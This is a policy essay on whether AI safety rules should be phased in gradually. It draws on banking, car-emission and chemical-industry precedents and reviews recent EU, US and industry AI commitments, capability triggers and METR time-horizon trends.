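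As with banks, one AI company's failure can hurt many others, and developers compete across countries with different regulators. But bank regulators had required capital ratios since the late 1980s and could check them against audited accounts. Investors also lose money when a bank fails, so they have a reason to prefer a safer one. An AI developer's investors may gain from an early release and lose little if it harms someone else. Announcing the final level in advance would probably produce less early compliance among developers than among banks, though an auditor could help by reporting which developers already meet it.

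### Cars: an extreme demand, met late

In the 1970 Clean Air Act, the US Congress took nearly the opposite approach. It required cars from the 1975 model year to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 models were allowed to. It also required a 90% cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. Carmakers had about five years to prepare, with no intermediate targets. In 1970 they had no system ready for mass production that could meet the limits. Legislators hoped the law would force them to develop one, which is why people call it technology-forcing.

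The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to certify each model before a company could sell it, and the fine for selling uncertified cars was up to $10,000 per car. A company that sold a million uncertified cars would have faced a fine of up to $10 billion. The threat wasn't fully believable because fines that large could have closed much of the industry.

The law let the EPA grant a one-year extension if the technology wasn't available despite good-faith efforts. The agency refused at first, but carmakers sued, and in 1973 a federal appeals court told it to reconsider. The EPA then granted the extension and set interim limits for 1975. Both the EPA and Congress later granted more extensions.

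| Pollutant | Original model year for the 90% cut | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 1975 | Applied from 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1975 | Applied from 1981, with waivers for some cars |
| Nitrogen oxides | 1976 | Congress set a weaker limit for 1981 and restored the original level only in the 1990s |

The law failed to meet its targets on time, but the interim limits for 1975 were already around 60% below the 1970 levels for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. Most new US cars that year had catalytic converters, which turn pollutants in the exhaust into less harmful gases. By the early 1980s, many cars had a more advanced type that also reduced nitrogen oxides. The EPA also required filling stations to sell unleaded petrol, because lead ruins the catalyst. Certification showed only that test cars met the limits, and cars on the road often polluted more, especially when owners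 maintained them badly or filled them with leaded petrol.

There are reasons to doubt that a gentler schedule would have produced the same technology with fewer missed deadlines. In 1969 the Justice Department settled a lawsuit that accused US carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls. Small annual cuts in emissions might have let them keep adjusting existing engines, but no adjustment could achieve the 90% cut the law required. The law also rewarded outsiders such as Honda, which built an engine that met the 1975 limits without a catalytic converter. This made it harder for the large US companies to say that nobody could comply.

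The EPA in effect phased in the standard by place as well as by date. It set tighter interim limits for California than for the other states so that carmakers would try catalysts there first.

Like car regulators, an AI regulator could test a product before its release and would face a few large companies that know much more than it does about what is possible. But inspectors can measure exhaust in grams per mile, and nobody has an equally accepted measure of how dangerous a model is. The car case is most relevant to requirements that demand an invention, such as a reliable way to detect hidden dangerous abilities. A developer doesn't need to invent anything to wait 30 days before releasing a finished model, so a strict early deadline for that requirement would mainly change its costs. In either case, a regulator that demands a great deal at once should expect requests for extensions, and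 needs a penalty small enough that it would be willing to impose it.

### Chemicals: a standard without penalties

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's main US trade association launched the Responsible Care program in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program led to cleaner factories.

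The programme had six codes with over 100 management practices, but no limits on pollution. Companies graded themselves each year and set their own targets, and the association said they could "move at the pace that's right for them". The phase-in had no dates or final level. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

King and Lenox used a public register of toxic emissions that covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous a spill would be, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type.

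Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join, as were larger and better-known ones. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members in the basic comparison. The gap was no longer significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, so they are cautious about concluding that the programme made members worse, but more confident that it didn't make them better.

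After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. One possible reason is that the programme led campaigners and officials to concentrate on companies outside it. Another is that members reported their emissions more carefully at first, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

Later research found worse results for pollution but better results for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried to correct for the kinds of companies that join. They estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year,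 a fall of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

A programme without penalties did better on accidents than on routine pollution, possibly because a company suffers much of the damage from an explosion at its own plant, while its neighbours suffer most of the harm from pollution. If AI developers are similar, a voluntary standard should work best for harms that embarrass the company, such as a stolen model, and worst for harms to other people.

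Responsible Care required independent certification from 2005, but this didn't clearly solve the problem. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other companies at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no detectable average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant average effect on accidents either. A certifier can confirm that a company has a plan to reduce pollution without confirming that pollution has fallen. An AI auditor who checks only whether a developer has a testing policy could make the same mistake.

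King and Lenox contrast the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects US nuclear plants. It has twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King argues in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

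The chemical industry's programme may still have given companies the protection they wanted. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the programme was set up. Voluntary standards could appeal to AI developers for the same reason, since a scandal at one developer can bring regulation on all of them. Competition law also limits how far either industry can punish its own members. But the chemical industry had a public register that let outsiders compare members with non-members, and AI has no equivalent.

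### Why history can't settle the question

These schedules weren't assigned at random, and negotiators may prefer to phase in standards that companies already expect to meet. That would make gradual schedules look better than they are.

Suppose companies meet easy standards 90% of the time and hard ones 30% of the time, whatever the schedule. Governments phase in 20 standards, 16 of them easy, and apply another 20 in full from the start, only 4 of them easy. On average, companies would meet 78% of the phased standards and 42% of the others, even though the schedule made no difference. The comparison can also be biased against phasing in. If companies get a phase-in only by showing that a standard is very expensive, the phased standards will be the hard ones.

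Participants also choose which standards to join. King and Lenox found that dirtier companies joined Responsible Care more often. With a voluntary AI standard, it is harder to tell whether the developers that sign are the ones that already test the most or the ones that most need a better reputation.

Other things also change while a standard is being phased in. Between 1987 and 1992, governments tightened the schedule for phasing out CFCs, set up a fund for developing countries and learned more about the damage to the ozone layer, while companies developed substitutes. Any of these could have improved compliance. Even the most careful studies of these cases compare companies inside a programme with companies outside it, or CFC substitutes with other molecules. They can show whether a standard had an effect, but not whether the same standard would have worked better on a different schedule.

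## How have phased AI rules and commitments held up so far?

AI rules and commitments have mostly held while their requirements were light. But as more expensive requirements approached, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI six days before they were due to start, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. Most other demanding requirements haven't started yet, so nobody knows whether developers will meet them.

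### Voluntary first, or binding now?

In the summer of 2026, Hassabis and Amodei proposed different ways to begin. Hassabis argues in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AI is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it, and that even experts disagree about what comes next. He therefore proposes changing the tests often, perhaps every quarter at first, and keeping them voluntary until they have proved "effective and robust". Developers would help write the first tests, but the standards body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

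Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, agrees that binding rules can come too early. He writes that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take. He says Anthropic learned from its own safety policy that developers following a rigid list of requirements could easily spend 95% of their effort on items that hardly matter, while the list missed some of the biggest risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that only required developers to publish information.

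He thinks that stage is over. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that AI could threaten banks and infrastructure through cyberattacks, and he thinks biological risks may soon follow. Because legislation is slow, he worries that governments are already at least a year behind. He compares frontier models to aircraft and wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests.

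Axios described this as a blocking power from "Day 1", but Amodei doesn't use that phrase, and his company's proposal to legislators includes a phase-in. Anthropic (2026) recommends that developers start using independent evaluators within six months of a law passing, because a mature evaluation industry doesn't exist yet. It adds that policymakers "could begin with a lighter-touch model" of the blocking power and revisit it later. In one version, the agency would have to sue the developer rather than block a release itself.

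Hassabis and Amodei therefore disagree less about phasing than it first appears. Hassabis would phase in the obligation to take a test. Amodei would impose it almost at once, though his company would accept a gradual start for the power to block. They disagree about whether today's tests are good enough to make compulsory.

Experience may not quickly show whether the tests work. To be 95% confident that a test misses fewer than one dangerous model in ten, the standards body would have to see it catch 29 dangerous models in a row. If four developers each released a model every three months, this would take almost two years even if every model were dangerous. The body could go faster by trying the tests on models it had deliberately made dangerous, but deciding when they are "effective and robust" would still take judgement.

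So it matters who decides, and Hassabis gives no date and doesn't say who would decide, though he wants independent members to hold a majority on the board, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, understands the practical case for a voluntary start but wants "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system, according to Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026).

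Hassabis's model for the body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US stockbrokers and is funded by them. FINRA's record suggests that a regulator may not use powers it gains later. In the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none, although a consulting firm counted at least 13 that deserved the label. Kahn also cites a former head of enforcement who said that some large brokerages find FINRA's fines cheaper than compliance.

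### Washington's changes of direction

The United States has moved from voluntary to compulsory reporting once. In July 2023, seven companies made non-binding safety promises to the White House. The promises covered only future models more powerful than any then available, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*. That October, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the compulsory stage lasted less than 15 months.

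In May 2026, the White House was considering compulsory security reviews before release, according to Settra's *The Framework Newsletter 05.12.2026* (2026). The executive order of 2 June asked only for voluntary access and stated that this part of the order created no licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's most powerful models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the government's actions together amount to a licensing system. Axios reports that Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the models' release, with no established procedure to follow.

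OpenAI became more cooperative after watching this. To avoid a similar freeze, it limited GPT-5.6 at first to partners that the government had vetted, and released it to the public after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department. Another developer might instead hesitate to share its next model, since showing officials a dangerous ability could lead them to freeze it, which would resemble the ratchet effect. OpenAI's response is only one case, but it fits the view that voluntary programmes work better when companies fear something worse.

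Compulsory testing would also need an agency able to do it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which federal testing is mandatory, but the testers can't block a release, and a developer can release its model if the testers miss their deadline. If the agency could test six models a year and developers released sixteen, ten would come out without a completed test.

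A voluntary period could give the government time to build that capacity, but there is little sign that this has happened. In November 2026, the federal testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

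### Late, withdrawn or untested

Developers still know what they will eventually have to do if a rule is delayed, but not if it is withdrawn. A rule that hasn't taken effect provides no evidence about compliance, however many developers have promised to follow it.

| Rule or promise | Original plan | What happened | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose AI | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Both dates held | Fines barely tested |
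| EU duties for high-risk AI | August 2026 and August 2027 | Moved to December 2027 and August 2028 | Late |
| Colorado's AI Act | February 2026 | Moved to June 2026, then legislators moved to replace it | Late, then withdrawn |
| Illinois's audits | 2028 | Not due yet | Untested |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | In force from 2023 | Anthropic made it conditional in February 2026 | Withdrawn in its original form |
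| White House accord | No dates | Companies signed in September 2026 | No deadline to miss |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | End of 2026 or early 2027 | No confirmed launch | Not late yet |

### Europe kept one timetable and moved another

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models, and developers of the most powerful ones have also had to assess and reduce serious risks.

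The European Commission, the EU's executive, couldn't fine those developers for another year. Companies could sign a code of practice explaining how to comply. If a signatory didn't carry out every commitment immediately, the Commission would treat it as acting in good faith during the first year. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

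Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission kept to these dates even though the code came out ten weeks late, which left developers about three weeks to read it before their duties began. The first year of these duties is weak evidence of how well developers will comply, because they faced little penalty for falling short.

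The rules for high-risk AI were postponed. They cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, where a faulty system can do serious harm, and they apply to far more companies. In July 2025, a group of large European companies asked for a two-year pause, and a Commission spokesman ruled out any delay, but the Commission proposed one in November. Legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the duties by 16 months, as Settra reports, and gave AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, an extra year. The amending law, known as the Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, just before the first high-risk duties were due on 2 August.

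Companies had lobbied for more time, but they also rightly complained that the technical standards they needed to show compliance weren't ready. The Commission at first wanted the duties to begin once the standards were available, by December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Legislators instead made those the fixed start dates. Industry experts help write the standards, so tying the start to their completion would have given companies a reason to work slowly.

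The delay also put companies that had prepared on time at a disadvantage. If compliance costs €3 million a year, a company that was ready in August 2026 will have spent €4 million more by December 2027 than one that waited because it expected the rules to be delayed. More companies may wait next time, and if enough of them are unprepared, another delay becomes more likely.

The general-purpose duties probably stayed on schedule when others did not partly because they applied to a few large developers, and partly because those developers had a code to follow, though it was finished barely in time. A regulator that wants to keep its dates should have its tests and definitions ready well before each step.

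### American states passed the gentler versions

The strictest US state AI bills have failed, while the more modest ones, which largely match what developers already do, have become law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison through June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2024, for example, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits from 2026. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but doesn't require audits.

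New York's RAISE Act became weaker before the governor signed it. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million, and the law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 brings back independent audits, but they don't start until 2028.

Together, the state laws look like a phase-in that starts with publication and adds audits later, though nobody planned it that way. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass all three. Developers will probably comply with the early requirements, since many were already publishing safety plans. As with any shallow agreement, their compliance will be weak evidence of whether they would accept a demanding one.

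The fines would need to be larger to enforce a costly requirement. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year earns about $1.7 billion a month. If releasing a model a month early raised that month's revenue by 1%, the developer would gain about $17 million. New York's maximum fine of $3 million wouldn't deter an early release, but the EU's maximum, $600 million for a company of this size, easily could.

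Illinois's audits may also never happen, because the federal government wants a national framework that would override state laws. Anthropic argues that Congress should override them only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the strictest measures the company proposes, which include independent evaluation. A weaker federal law passed before 2028 could cancel the audits before anyone learned whether they work.

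Something similar happened in Colorado, whose 2024 law aimed to prevent discrimination by AI in areas such as hiring and housing. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and in May they moved to replace it with lighter disclosure rules. Delaying a law can help a regulator prepare, but it also gives opponents more time to campaign against it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy was a phased standard that the company set for itself. It required stronger safeguards as Anthropic's models became more capable, and the company promised to pause training if it couldn't provide them in time. Anthropic carried out one of the steps in May 2025 by releasing Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and stronger protection against misuse for weapons.

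In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its unconditional promise to pause. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk.

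The change resembles the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which developers comply only until the stakes stop growing. The new condition also lifts the promise when it would be most useful, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model a race is most dangerous when the leaders know they are close.

A more charitable reading is that a promise a company would break under pressure isn't worth much, and it may be better to admit this in advance. Amodei's complaint about rigid lists also applies, since the 2023 policy committed Anthropic to safeguards for models that nobody had built yet. Either way, the episode suggests that a developer's promise is less secure when its rivals haven't made the same one.

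Developers sometimes stop without such a promise. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Earlier that month, Amodei called for the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that developers already have strong reasons to go at a safe pace. Amodei's proposal fits Anthropic's February argument that a pause works only if others join. A joint slowdown does, however, raise questions of competition law.

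### How well companies kept earlier promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies that had joined the commitments in July 2023 or later. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. The scores depend on what companies had made public, so a company that protected its weights well but said nothing about it would also get zero.

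The next set of promises was stricter. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish plans for measuring the risks of their frontier models. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model, in extreme cases, if they couldn't reduce its risks enough, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. Each company could set its own limit for unacceptable risk, but the pledge made no exception for close races, so Anthropic's revised policy is hard to reconcile with it.

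The Seoul plans were due by the Paris summit in February 2025. Four more companies signed after the Seoul summit, and 12 of the 20 signatories eventually published a plan. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline. It promised a final version within three months and took about six.

The published plans were also weak by the standards of other dangerous industries. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) compared the 12 plans with risk management in those industries and gave them scores between 8% and 35%. A low score doesn't mean that a company broke its word, because the Seoul pledge didn't require plans of that standard.

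Newer scores have risen a little. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger AI safety, grades the leading developers on their safety practices. Between December 2024 and December 2025, Anthropic went from C to C+, OpenAI from D+ to C+ and Google DeepMind from D+ to C. The institute changed its criteria between editions, which may explain part of the rise. Still, these three companies seem to have done somewhat more over time without a law requiring it. None of the other five companies in the later edition scored above D.

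### An accord with no dates

On 29 September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* describes the four layers of control they agreed to. Each company will set up internal controls to monitor its models and give an internal team the authority to make those controls work. An external auditor will check both. A committee of independent board members will oversee the team and review the auditor's reports.

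The accord has no deadlines, required test results or penalties. It isn't a phase-in, because it sets no later requirements for the companies to meet. In this respect it resembles the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, though the accord includes outside auditors from the start. But it lacks an equivalent of the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous, so voluntary commitments haven't become steadily stricter over time.

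The Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, likes this flexibility because companies can choose their own auditors without waiting for the government to license any. Anthropic warns that a company might pick the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and, at least when the stakes are high, assign the best ones to developers at random.

The Cato Institute notes that the FTC might punish a company that breaks a public promise. But a promise of "robust internal controls" would be hard to enforce this way because nobody has defined how robust they must be. A promise to hold every model for 30 days would be much easier to check.

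Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". But if only a company's own board sees its auditor's report, the companies will have little information for judging whether their rivals comply.

In early November, the administration still hadn't said how it would monitor the accord, the Associated Press reports. Trump had by then named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, but the force has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

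### The developers' own standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning an organisation tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In September, the Hong Kong news service etnet reported that their working group had met several times since July (*【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構*, 2026). The companies first wanted federal oversight, as Hassabis had proposed. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Altman said the leading developers should set up a body even without the government.

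The new body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies were still discussing whether it would also test models itself, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*. It would turn the three companies' existing promises into specific requirements that someone could check, which would fix one weakness of the White House accord. But the companies haven't said what would happen to a member that failed to meet them.

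The companies hope to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to the original report, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. One news aggregator describes it as already launched, but this appears to be a mistake, as no reliable report of a launch seems to have followed. Hassabis had hoped for a working body before the end of the year, so an opening in early 2027 would be only slightly late. The authority would also open without the federal oversight that his plan relied on to make testing compulsory, which is a larger change than the delay.

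## How long can a phase-in last when AI capabilities are rising quickly?

A phase-in can take up most of the period a regulator is worried about if it makes developers much more likely to comply afterwards. If it makes them only slightly more likely to comply, even a few months may be too long. AI models also change so much in a year that a date chosen in advance for the full standards to take effect may come too late. A rule that tightens when a model reaches a dangerous ability avoids this problem, but developers can dispute whether a model has reached it, or hide that it has.

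### A break-even length

The calculation below illustrates how long weaker early protection is worth accepting for better compliance later. It isn't a result from any study.

Let H be the period of concern and L the length of the phase-in. Let a be the average protection during the phase-in, from 0 for none to 1 for what the final standard gives when everyone meets it. Let g be the chance of lasting compliance after a gradual start, and f the chance after a full start. If harm would otherwise arrive at a constant rate, the phase-in protects people better over the whole period when

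aL + g(H − L) > fH.

As long as g is greater than a, this is the same as

L/H < (g − f)/(g − a).

The final success rates in the 2020 version of *One Step at a Time* give g = 0.611 and f = 0.167. If the phase-in protects nobody until it ends (a = 0), the limit is about 73% of the period of concern, or 3.6 years out of five.

These rates come from people risking a few cents in a game where nobody could gain by cheating, so they are not estimates for AI developers. The limit also shrinks quickly as f approaches g.

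| Chance of lasting compliance after a full start (f) | Longest worthwhile phase-in, if g = 61.1% and a = 0 | Out of five years |
|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 73% of the period | 3.6 years |
| 30% | 51% | 2.5 years |
| 50% | 18% | 11 months |
| 60% | 2% | 1 month |

In Kamijo and colleagues' experiment, groups with an automatically rising cap ended with slightly less effort than groups with a constant cap. If developers behaved the same way, g would be below f, and even a one-month phase-in that gave no early protection would be a mistake.

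Setting a to zero may understate the protection from shorter holds. In the four-developer example, the first five holds average 15 days, half the final requirement. If 15 days of testing gave half the protection of 30 and everyone complied, a would be 0.5. A full start gives only 0.167, so the phase-in would provide more protection whatever its length. But if a dangerous fault takes 20 days to find, testing for 5, 10 or 15 days may not find it.

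The formula may also undervalue a full start, because it assumes that compliance either lasts or fails immediately. In public goods games, contributions usually start higher and then decline. If a full start gave half of the full protection in the first year and 16.7% in the next four, the limit in the first row would fall from 3.6 years to 3.1.

### Harm that grows, and harm that comes once

Weak early standards matter less if most of the harm comes later. If harm starts at zero and grows steadily over a fixed period, only a quarter of it occurs in the first half. The formula's limit then applies to (L/H)² instead of L/H, so the longest worthwhile phase-in rises from 73% of the period to 85%. With f at 50%, it rises from 18% to 43%.

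However, faster progress could also bring the dangerous years closer. If the period of concern is two years instead of five, 85% of it is only about 20 months.

The calculation changes again if the main concern is a single irreversible disaster, such as the theft of a model that can help people make biological weapons. Good compliance in later years can't make up for such a disaster, so the calculation should count only the protection in place when the danger arrives. If it arrives while developers hold their models for only 5 days, a 61% chance of later compliance does nothing to prevent the disaster.

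A regulator that doesn't know when the danger will arrive can replace L/H in the formula with the chance that it arrives before the phase-in ends. Suppose that chance is 50% for a one-year phase-in and 80% for a two-year one. With the laboratory rates, the limit is 73%, so only the one-year phase-in is acceptable. If f is 50%, the limit is 18% and neither is acceptable.

### How far models advance during a phase-in

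The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model has an even chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that task length is measured by the time a human expert would need, not the time the AI spends working.

The longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). METR updated its estimates in November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

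The 30-day hold first applies to each developer's sixth model. If each of the four developers releases a model every three months, its sixth comes out 15 months after its first. The table shows how much the horizon would grow over that phase-in and others if the trend continued.

| Length of phase-in | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
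| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 15 months | 4.4 times | 18 times |
| 2 years | 11 times | 102 times |
| 3 years | 35 times | 1,024 times |

At the faster rate, the EU's 16-month postponement of its high-risk rules would span a 22-fold increase. A six-year phase-in, like the one banks had, would span a millionfold increase, which is mainly a reason not to extend the trend that far.

A task that takes 18 times as long isn't 18 times as dangerous, and the horizons are uncertain. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full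 title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The growth rate of AI time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum post, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and some of the earlier growth came from crossing this easier range.

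METR's standard tasks also have clear answers that a computer can check. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The figures for real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents with a horizon of a full working week should do much better. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. Even so, success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven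 months, less than half of the 15-month phase-in.

Forecasts can also be too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40 hours. By November it was about a working week, although METR had changed its set of tasks by then. A regulator who had based a three-year schedule on that forecast would have fallen behind in the first year.

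Yearly reviews may not be enough to correct a phase-in schedule. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had to update their international report on AI safety early because the field was moving too fast for one edition a year.

### Capability triggers

A capability trigger raises the requirement when a model reaches a defined ability, whatever the date. Developers therefore get more time if progress is slow and less if it is fast. For example, a rule might require a 5-day hold for ordinary models and a 30-day hold for any model that can carry out a serious cyberattack without help.

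Anthropic's safety policy contains a trigger for AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from more computing power or other resources. By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

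Whether Anthropic had reached this trigger was disputed in the autumn of 2026. In August the company said it hadn't. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that progress had roughly doubled. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows what Anthropic told investors and users over the next few days.

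| Date in 2026 | Who | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Early November | Anthropic, in its share prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | Progress is about twice as fast, but the true figure could be 1.3 or 3 times |
| 6 November | Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment | Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already |
| 9 November | Anthropic, in its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
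| 10 November | Anthropic, in a revised prospectus | It has met the threshold, judging by the models it expects to build |

Everyone in the table could be acting in good faith. METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark were rising 1.9 times as fast as they had before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The trigger is 2, well inside that interval, so it's unclear from the data whether Anthropic had reached it.

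The answer also depends on what people measure and which models they include. METR found that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A trigger based on that survey would have taken effect long before one based on benchmark scores. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 after METR included recent models that Anthropic had not released. A trigger that applies only to released models would not cover unreleased ones that a company uses to build the next generation.

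Outsiders can't check the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Missed and hidden triggers

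A developer can pass a trigger between two tests. Suppose a rule tightens when a model's horizon reaches 100 hours, and an auditor tests each developer's best model every three months. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a developer whose best model is at 60 hours could have one at 107 hours by the next test. To avoid being late, the auditor would have to tighten the rule at 56 hours. If its measurements might also be too low by a factor of 2.3, it would have to tighten the rule at 24 hours. GPT-6 Astra appears to have passed that level already, so a trigger this cautious could apply immediately.

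Anthropic's policy also has an early-warning threshold for automated research, and even that warning may have come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

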